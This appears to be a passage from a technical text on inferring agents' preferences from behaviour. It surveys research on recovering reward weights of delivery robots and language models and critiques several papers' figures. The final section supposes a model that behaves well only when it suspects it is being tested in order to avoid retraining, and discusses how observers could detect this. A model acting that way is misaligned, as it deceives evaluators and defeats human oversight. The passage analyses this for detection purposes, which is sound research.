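A helper who corrected for the second robot's mistake would accept a route that saves it one minute but uses an extra unit of energy, and would refuse that route for the first robot. Other distortions can make the same behaviour fit any positive ratio of the weights, because dividing a feature's weight by k doesn't change behaviour if the planner also multiplies that feature by k. Even with the right features, the right signs and unlimited data, the observer's estimate depends on her assumption that the planner measures both features accurately.

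### Data from many environments

Watching an agent in a second environment can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping if the observer knows the behavioural model. It can't distinguish a reversed pair from the original when the planner is unknown, because both produce the same behaviour in every environment. The two delivery robots can't be told apart this way either, since they also match each other in every environment.

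New environments can still rule out some planners. With the trapdoor in the corridor, an optimal settler would stop at position 1, while a planner that always steps right twice would fall through, so seeing the agent stop would rule out the second planner. It wouldn't rule out a planner that ignores its reward and is programmed to work out how to get as far right as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observing the agent in many tasks doesn't necessarily resolve this ambiguity.

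### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". To infer the agent's reward, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which say what counts as approximately rational or which rewards are plausible. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

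Earlier examples relied on several of these assumptions. Evans and colleagues treated an agent's undiscounted values as its real preferences and its impatience as a bias. An analyst who treats the robot's coefficients as its objective weights assumes that the robot doesn't miscount minutes.

The observer can infer more if she assumes more about how the agent chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent has no regret, meaning that its average loss compared with the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, she can generally infer no more than its preferred action in each state. If she assumes that it chooses by the Boltzmann rule, she can estimate the whole reward, with an error bound that depends on how often the agent visits each state.

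An observer can also start from a known goal and use behaviour to learn about the rest of the agent. Rawat and Rust give the example of a server in a game, whose reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. With suitable restrictions on beliefs, the observer can infer what the server expects to happen from the server's choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalises this idea. If an agent with a known utility chooses well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects that utility.

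The method is to find the point where the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose an agent wants to cure patients and has two treatments, the first of which works only on one type of patient and the second only on the rest. The experimenter varies the proportion of the first type. If the agent switches to the first treatment when that proportion reaches 25%, it must believe that the first treatment is three times as effective on its type of patient as the second is on the rest.

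### Learning the planner from demonstrations

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) test whether a few broad assumptions can replace a detailed model of an agent's biases. They assume that the agent plans the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough, because an agent that minimises −R in every task satisfies this assumption and behaves exactly like one that maximises R. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some of the tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

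One approach models the agent's planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The network's layers imitate repeated Bellman updates, but it can learn to plan badly. An analyst can adjust the network to fit behaviour whose reward she knows, or keep the network fixed and adjust the reward to fit the behaviour.

When some rewards are known, Shah and colleagues train the network on 7,000 of the agent's policies, then use it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. When no rewards are known, they first train the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies. They use this network to make an initial guess at the rewards behind 8,000 of the agent's policies, then adjust the network and the rewards together. They use the second assumption only to set this starting point.

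The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with walls, slippery moves and seven squares with non-zero rewards. Six simulated agents acted without noise. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, two discounted hyperbolically, and two overestimated or underestimated how likely the most probable outcome was. Six more were versions of these with Boltzmann noise. The score is the return from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return. Averaged over the agents, the scores were:

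| How the analyst models the agent | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network trained on the agent, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network trained on the agent, starting from optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| The same without the optimal start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
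| Exact calculation for an optimal agent | 96 | 48 | 72 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than training the network on a standard model of rationality. But the network planned imprecisely. When the agent was optimal, the exact calculation scored 98%, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from this imprecision is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

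The paper's conclusion fits the agents without noise better than the noisy ones. For the optimal agent with added Boltzmann noise, the exact calculation scored 9%, while both learned planners scored 91%. An analyst who expected noise would presumably have used an exact Boltzmann model, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The version without the optimal start is the closest to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and it recovered essentially nothing. It scored the same 2.6% for every agent, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with what the agents wanted. Yet it predicted behaviour better than the other methods. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions. The version with the optimal start predicted 64%, and the exact calculation, which inferred the reward almost perfectly, predicted only 26%. Agents often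 have several equally good moves, which makes it hard for any method to predict their actions accurately. Even so, an observer who selected a method by its predictions would have ended up with useless rewards.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple and simulated. They also think people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption that the planner is the same across tasks. Known rewards may also be hard to obtain, since the observer needed them for 7,000 tasks.

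### Why the model of mistakes matters most

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) argues that better prediction isn't enough. He imagines giving an AI system unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking it to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because nobody has to collect data or worry about computation, but he still considers it wide open.

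In his view, a perfectly accurate model of a person would only let the system imitate her. To do better than she does, the system has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so he calls the error model "the main affair". For example, a system that predicted the two delivery robots perfectly still couldn't determine whether to correct how they count minutes.

Christiano thinks that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Simple error models can work in narrow domains, such as driving, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

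### Psychology, stated preferences and the agent's mechanism

One reply is that psychologists already know a good deal about human error. They can measure some biases in tasks where the reward is fairly clear, as in Shah and colleagues' first method, and use the results elsewhere. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and using known biases. Another idea is to treat biases as the best use of limited thinking time, which would suggest which planners are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice and object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected them to pursue. Christiano suspects that cognitive science is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it.

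These doubts apply more to a complete theory of human values than to a particular weight. If experiments showed that drivers consistently underestimate short delays by half, an analyst could correct her estimate of the value of time, provided that drivers do the same on the roads she studies. She would still be assuming that the underestimate is a mistake and not part of what drivers want.

Another reply is to ask the agent. A smoker who says he wishes he could quit gives evidence about which of his choices are mistakes. But speaking is also behaviour, and an unrestricted planner could make an agent say the opposite of what it wants, so the observer has to assume that the agent is sincere and knows its own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their values can depend on the order of the questions. The assumption will therefore sometimes fail, but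 it is much weaker than a full theory of human error.

Finally, an observer may be able to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet instead of folding. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants the money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to flatter him, her program judges his hand from his confident manner and calls if her chance is below one half. Both programs call here, but reading the code would show whether she wants to win.

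This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables. Even with labels, it may be unclear from the code what counts as a weight. If the second delivery robot's code multiplies minutes by 0.8 and then by 0.5, an engineer still has to decide whether the 0.5 is an error or part of the robot's objective. Most people would call it an error if it came from a faulty clock, but if a designer put it there on purpose, the robot's weight on time is 0.4.

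## Language models with known priorities: can the weights be read back?

Developers don't write a language model's objective weights into its code, but an experimenter can tell the model what to value, infer weights from its choices and compare them with her instructions. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* with Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, which each have about 30 billion parameters.

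Each model played three games with a partner that followed a fixed rule disclosed in the prompt. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, this number was a contribution. The contributor got back less than it put in, but its partner also gained. Contributions helped the environment in some scenarios and harmed it in others. In the collective-risk game, players who contributed too little between them might lose some of their remaining tokens and damage the environment. In the shared-resource game, the number was the effort a player put into harvesting a common stock. Effort became less productive as total effort rose, and the stock collapsed if the players took too much.

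### Four things to care about

Let X be the player's total tokens, Y the partner's, and E the environmental outcome, which has its own units and never counts towards anyone's tokens. The assumed utility is

U = (1/10) × { w_M [ (1 − a)X + aY ] − w_I |X − Y| + w_N E }

Here w_M is the weight on tokens, a (for altruism) is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's tokens, and w_N is the weight on the environment. A positive w_I penalises a gap between the players, and a negative w_I rewards it.

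Abels and colleagues require w_M + |w_I| + w_N = 1. This fixes the scale of the weights, which is confounded with the precision, as it was for the delivery robot. Choices therefore identify only exchange rates. For a selfish player, w_N/w_M is the number of tokens it would give up for one more unit of the environment.

Altruism and dislike of inequality can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one player has w_M = 1 and a = 0.25, so it values its own tokens three times as much as its partner's. Another has w_M = 0.8, a = 0 and w_I = 0.2. While this second player is ahead, a token for its partner narrows the gap, so it values tokens in the same three-to-one ratio. An observer can tell the two apart only when the player is behind. The first would still give up a little to help its partner, but the second would give up tokens to make its partner poorer. Some scenarios gave one side a lead of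 10 or 30 tokens at the start, which helps to separate the two motives.

### From weights to choices

The model of behaviour has five parameters:

| Parameter | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Precision β | How closely choices follow their calculated values |
| Discount factor γ | How much later rounds count |
| Short planning ω | The probability that the player considers only the current round |
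| Repetition b | A tendency to repeat the last choice, or to avoid it |
| Lapse rate ε | The probability of choosing at random |

Together they give the probability of each of the 11 possible choices:

P(choice) = (1 − ε) × [ (1 − ω) p_far + ω p_near ] + ε/11

The Boltzmann rule, with an adjustment for repetition, gives p_far for a player who looks ahead to the last round and p_near for one who doesn't.

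These parameters matter because a short-sighted but generous player can behave like a patient, selfish one. Suppose that in the public goods game, a contributed token returns 0.6 to the player and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's contribution from the previous round. A player who contributes a token loses 0.4 now and gains 0.8 next round. A selfish player contributes if its discount factor is above 0.5. A player who considers only the current round contributes if its altruism is above one third. In the last round the selfish player would stop contributing and the generous one would continue, so it helps to distinguish them that the games lasted from one to five rounds.

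The prompts described 24 profiles of priorities in words, without numbers. A profile could put all the weight on tokens, inequality or the environment, or divide it equally between two or all three of them. The weight on inequality could favour less of it or more, and the weight on tokens could apply to the player's own, the partner's, or both equally. One profile described a player indifferent to everything, so it had no weights to recover.

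Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios for each game and repeated 100 of them ten times. They fitted each combination of language model, profile and game separately, using Bayesian inference. Their prior treated every division of the weights as equally likely and favoured far-sighted planning and consistent choices. They sampled the weights and behavioural parameters together from the posterior, so the uncertainty about the weights also reflects uncertainty about planning and noise. The estimates below are posterior medians.

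### Did the instructed weights come back?

Instructed and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the shared-resource game. Averages over the language models show where the estimates went wrong. The last column comes from a separate set of one-shot tasks:

| Instruction | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from one-shot tasks |
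|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on tokens | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weight on inequality | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| | −1/2 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Extreme weights are recovered well, but the games barely distinguish a weight of one third from a weight of one half. Confusing the two substantially changes the implied exchange rate. A selfish player with a weight of one third on each of the three objectives would give up one token for one unit of the environment. If its weight on tokens were 0.47 and the other two objectives shared the rest equally, it would give up only 0.56 tokens for that unit.

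A high correlation can hide this problem. Suppose a method recovered weights of 0 and 1 perfectly but returned 0.48 whether the target was a third or a half. Over the 23 profiles with targets, the correlation for the weight on tokens would still be 0.97. The published correlations also pool different kinds of weight. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that good agreement at the extremes doesn't show that the method can distinguish nearby weights.

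Another large gap appeared when the prompt told models to care only about the environment. The estimated weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

### Disobedience, an uninformative game or a wrong model?

Nobody knows whether a language model adopted the priorities it was instructed to have. Even a perfectly obedient model could miss the target weights, because the researchers had to translate the instructions from words into numbers. For example, one prompt instructs the model to care strongly about both its own tokens and the environment, and to balance them. The researchers set the target weights at one half each, which makes one environmental unit worth exactly one token, but the prompt doesn't specify that rate.

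A model might instead weigh the goals by how much each outcome could vary in a given scenario. The range of possible environmental outcomes was 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 times the average range of earnings, depending on the scenario. A model that always treated the two ranges as equally important would value an environmental unit at about two tokens when the environmental range was half the earnings range, and at about half a token when it was double. No single exchange rate would describe this model, even though it would be interpreting the prompt sensibly.

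The purely environmental instruction leaves less room for interpretation, but a player's priorities can still be hard to infer from its choices in the shared-resource game. Abels and colleagues point out that a player who limits its harvest can protect both its earnings and the stock, so selfish and environmental players may make similar choices. In some scenarios the player's choice doesn't affect the environment, for example when the stock is so small that the partner's harvest alone is enough to destroy it.

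Ties between actions can also distort the fitted weights. Suppose the stock is at its maximum of 25 and can regrow by 10 a round, and the partner harvests 5. Any effort from 0 to 5 leaves the stock full, so a purely environmental player has no reason to prefer any of them. Under one of the study's payoff settings, an effort of 5 earns 18 tokens and an effort of 0 earns 10. If a language model breaks such ties in favour of tokens, a tiny weight on tokens could explain its choices, provided its precision is very high. But if the model also makes mistakes when its choice does affect the environment, the fitted precision may have to be lower, which would require a larger weight on tokens to explain how consistently the model breaks the ties.

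The prior could explain part of the gap, because it pulls the estimated weight on the environment towards 0.29, the prior's median and the estimate we would get if the choices carried no information. That pull can't easily explain why a target of one third was estimated at 0.47, since it would tend to lower the estimate. A more likely reason is that the weights must sum to one, so an error in one weight forces an error in at least one other. When models were told to put half their weight on seeking inequality, that weight was estimated at 0.27, and the missing share had to be added to the estimates for tokens or the environment.

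Abels and colleagues also fixed the weights at their targets and refitted only the behavioural parameters. In every game and on all six of their measures, this predicted choices in new scenarios less well than a fit with free weights. The choices must therefore carry some information about the weights, because otherwise fixing them would not have made the predictions worse. This doesn't show that the language models departed from their targets, because when the behavioural model is misspecified, the pseudo-true weights can predict choices better than the true ones.

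A parameter recovery test on the same scenarios would help explain these estimates, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports one. If the method also estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48 for simulated players whose true weights were one third and one half, the games or the fitting method would be at fault. If it recovered the true weights, the language models would have to differ from the assumed players, either in their priorities or in how they choose.

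### Simpler models and other games

Another comparison left the weights free but assumed that the players planned perfectly and chose with almost no noise. Predictions got worse on every measure. Some of the decline was inevitable because Abels and colleagues set the precision to 10,000. At that precision, a selfish player would choose an option that earned one token less than the best with a probability of about e^−1000, so a single such choice makes the likelihood extremely small. The share of choices predicted correctly also fell, which is better evidence that the behavioural parameters are useful.

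None of the comparisons fits only the weights and the precision, leaving out discounting, short planning, repetition and lapses. It is therefore unclear how much these four parameters improve the predictions, or how much the weights would change without them.

Abels and colleagues also used the weights and behavioural parameters fitted to one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. In most cases, these predictions matched the exact choice at least as often as those of a benchmark that used the instructed weights and assumed optimal play. Fits from the collective-risk game best predicted choices in the other two games.

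Weights estimated in one game correlated with weights estimated in another about as strongly as the instructions did, and sometimes more strongly, so some departures from the instructions must recur across games. The language models may have stable priorities that differ from what the prompts requested. Another possible explanation is that the same misspecification recurs, since every fit uses the same utility function and the same five parameters.

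### What one-shot tasks suggest

The one-shot tasks were 15 sets of choices, most taken from research on people, such as dividing tokens with another person or giving up tokens for an environmental cause. Without instructions about what to value, all three language models gave the other person's tokens about as much weight as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, almost all the weight the same models gave to tokens went to their own, and they gave the environment much less weight.

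In the last round of every game, the model also earned more than the weights from the one-shot tasks predicted. Nothing comes after the last round, so poor planning can't be the only reason for the gap. This resembles the mismatch in the diagnosis study, where the costs that models reported often didn't explain their decisions.

The models could be consistent despite the mismatch, because Y and E stand for different things in the two settings. In the one-shot tasks, Y goes to a passive recipient, and E goes to an environmental organisation or pays to retire emission permits. In the games, Y goes to a player that follows a published rule, and E is a number of experimental units. A model could reasonably give more weight to both Y and E in the one-shot tasks.

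### Reconstructing a reward from training

A training reward is a firmer standard than a prompt because an experimenter can calculate its exact value for any text. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that reward from pairs of outputs, each containing a non-toxic output from the trained model and a toxic one from the original model. The reconstructed reward is a weighted sum of the numbers the original model uses to represent a text internally, with the weights fitted to make the non-toxic output in each pair score higher.

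The reconstructed rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Both rewards scored slightly higher than the classifier that had provided the training reward. A perfect copy of the classifier would have scored lower, so accuracy doesn't measure how closely a reconstruction matches the training reward. The choice of pairs also makes the task easier, because the observer must already know that toxicity is what matters.

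Joselowitz and colleagues produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model, one after each training pass. Eight of them sorted texts about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some mainly rewarded harmless text, and others mainly penalised toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because each version could represent a different human preference. But every version came from the same language model, which had learnt from a single classifier, so the differences come from the fitting rather than from differences between people.

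Retraining the smaller original model with a good reconstructed reward lowered its toxicity ratio from 0.056 to 0.041, compared with 0.042 for the classifier's reward. The reconstruction is clearly useful for reducing toxicity, but it provides little evidence about recovering objective weights, because the task had only one main objective and no trade-off to measure.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on pairs that the reconstructed reward ranks wrongly or nearly equally. They call these pairs failures and fit them with stricter requirements. Besides testing how well the reward classifies texts, they measure its distance from the training reward with a version of the STARC metric. They subtract the average score from both sets of scores, divide each set by its total absolute size, and add up the absolute differences. The distance can range from 0 to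 2. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and higher is better:

| Method | F1 | Distance from the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum margin | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Maximum margin, failures identified with true labels | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Maximum entropy, failures identified with true labels | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Maximum margin, failures identified without labels | 0.77 | 0.85 |
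| Maximum entropy, failures identified without labels | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The two methods that classify best recover the rewards furthest from the training reward. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels comes closest, but their figures contradict this.

They also prove that stricter requirements leave fewer compatible rewards, and conclude that the distance from the true reward can't increase. That doesn't follow, because the requirements may exclude the true reward. By chance, the trained model will sometimes produce the more toxic output of a pair. The true reward then gives the supposedly worse output a higher score, and a method that treats this as a failure and tries to correct it will move away from the true reward. This may be why the distance rose when the method had no labels to identify failures.

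### Does the same ranking mean the same weights?

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a formula for the policy that training should produce. Suppose training maximises a reward R minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and let κ be the strength of the penalty. For prompt x and answer y, the best new policy is proportional to

π_old(y | x) × exp( R(x, y)/κ )

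Taking logarithms gives

R(x, y) = κ log[ π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on x

The last term adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer is better. The scale of the reward is confounded with κ, much as the robot's weights were with its precision. Beigi and colleagues estimate the log ratio by training a network to pick out the new model's answer when it is mixed with four from the old one.

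The test used five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards put 84% to 88% of pairs in the same order. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the lowest correlation, but it is the highest in the results.

Badly wrong weights can still produce such figures. Suppose the true reward weights accuracy and politeness equally, while the reconstructed one gives accuracy three times the weight of politeness. If the two features are independent, equally variable and normally distributed, the rewards still have a rank correlation of 0.89 and order 85% of pairs the same way. If accurate answers also tend to be polite, with a correlation of 0.5 between the features, the rank correlation rises to 0.96. To find the relative weights, an observer needs answers that are accurate but rude, or polite but wrong.

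Beigi and colleagues also trained the original language model again with the reconstructed reward. An AI judge preferred the result to the model trained on the true reward in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This is good evidence that the reconstructed reward produces similar behaviour under the same kind of training. But as in the corridor, different rewards can produce similar behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in a new one. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit, and say they don't need the exact one to find and remove flaws such as rewarding answers for being long.

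The study split the reconstructed reward into many learned features, each with a fixed coefficient. One analysis found 22 features that inflated the scores of long answers, including features for restating a point and for adding unnecessary caveats. These coefficients come closest to objective weights, but the study has no true coefficients to compare them with. A better test would use a reward with several objectives and published weights, and check whether the method recovers the ratios between those weights. ArmoRM, the only reward model in the study designed around multiple objectives, had the lowest rank correlation.

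The formula also assumes that training has reached its optimum. Suppose the reward gives brevity and accuracy equal weight, but when training stops the language model has made 90% of the optimal change in brevity and only 45% of the optimal change in accuracy. An observer who applies the formula will wrongly infer that brevity has twice the weight of accuracy, because the model has moved twice as far towards the optimum in brevity.

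### Weighing truth against kindness

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) borrows a model of how people choose polite words. In each story, a speaker privately rates something, such as another person's cake, from 1 to 5 stars and has to tell that person what they think of it. A language model chooses what the speaker would say from four adjectives and their negations, such as "not amazing".

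The assumed utility is a weighted sum of three terms. The informational term is the log probability that a listener will infer the true rating. The social term is the rating the listener will expect after hearing the words. The presentational term measures how well the words convey the mixture of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

Suppose the cake deserves 1 star. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the presentational term. A listener who hears "terrible" gives 1 star a probability of 0.8 and expects a rating of 1.2. A listener who hears "not amazing" gives 1 star a probability of 0.3 and expects a rating of 2.4. "Terrible" therefore scores log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 higher on information, and "not amazing" scores 1.2 higher on kindness. The speaker should prefer "not amazing" if the social weight is more than 0.82 times the informational weight.

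This calculation depends on how listeners interpret the words, so the observer again needs to know the agent's beliefs as well as its choices. Murthy and colleagues measure some of these beliefs by asking the language model separately whether each description is true of each rating. They then use Bayesian inference to estimate the weights, the projected mixture and the precision together.

Instructing commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, kind or both shifted the estimated weights in the expected directions, and more strongly than the same instructions do for people. The prompts had no numerical targets, so this tests only whether the method detects the direction of a change. The estimated parameters had an average squared error of 0.03 on held-out data, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters, which are a weak baseline.

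The comparison with people is hard to interpret because the social term is measured in rating units, which differ between the two studies. The human study used ratings from 0 to 3 hearts, while Murthy and colleagues used 1 to 5 stars, so one heart covers the same share of its scale as 1.33 stars. If everything else stays the same, an attitude that gives a weight of 0.4 per heart gives only 0.3 per star.

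Changes in the weights within the same scale are easier to trust. Murthy and colleagues followed eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model appeared to matter more than the feedback or the method.

### An agent that behaves differently when tested

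All these studies assume that a language model follows the same objective in an experiment as it does elsewhere. If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour in tests may not reveal which of several objectives it has.

Suppose one model limits its harvest of a shared stock because its objective gives weight to the stock. A second model's objective gives weight only to its own tokens. Harvesting more would earn the second model 8 extra tokens, but it expects that developers would retrain it if the episode is a test, which it counts as a loss of 40 tokens. If it assigns probability q to being in a test, it holds back when 40q is more than 8, or q is above 0.2. In an obvious test, the two models make the same choices, so more tests of the same kind will never distinguish them.

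The selfish model plans well and makes no mistakes. It needn't have a strange decision procedure of the kind used in the impossibility theorems. But its choices depend on whether an episode is a test, and the observer has data only from tests. She could fit those choices perfectly and infer a high weight on the stock, but the selfish model would harvest freely once it inferred that it was not being tested.

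She has to vary q to tell the models apart, just as she would vary energy and time for the delivery robot. She could hide tests among ordinary tasks or record choices in normal use, although a model that suspects monitoring may treat normal use as a test too. If the selfish model recognises every test, no test will bring q below 0.2. If it fails to recognise one test in 20, she would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it harvest more at least once.

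She could still miss the evidence if her model of behaviour includes a lapse rate, like the one Abels and colleagues use, because the fit might count a few unusually large harvests as random choices. Lapses should be spread evenly over all 11 options, whereas the selfish model's exceptions would cluster around the most profitable one, so she should check which choices the fit counts as lapses.
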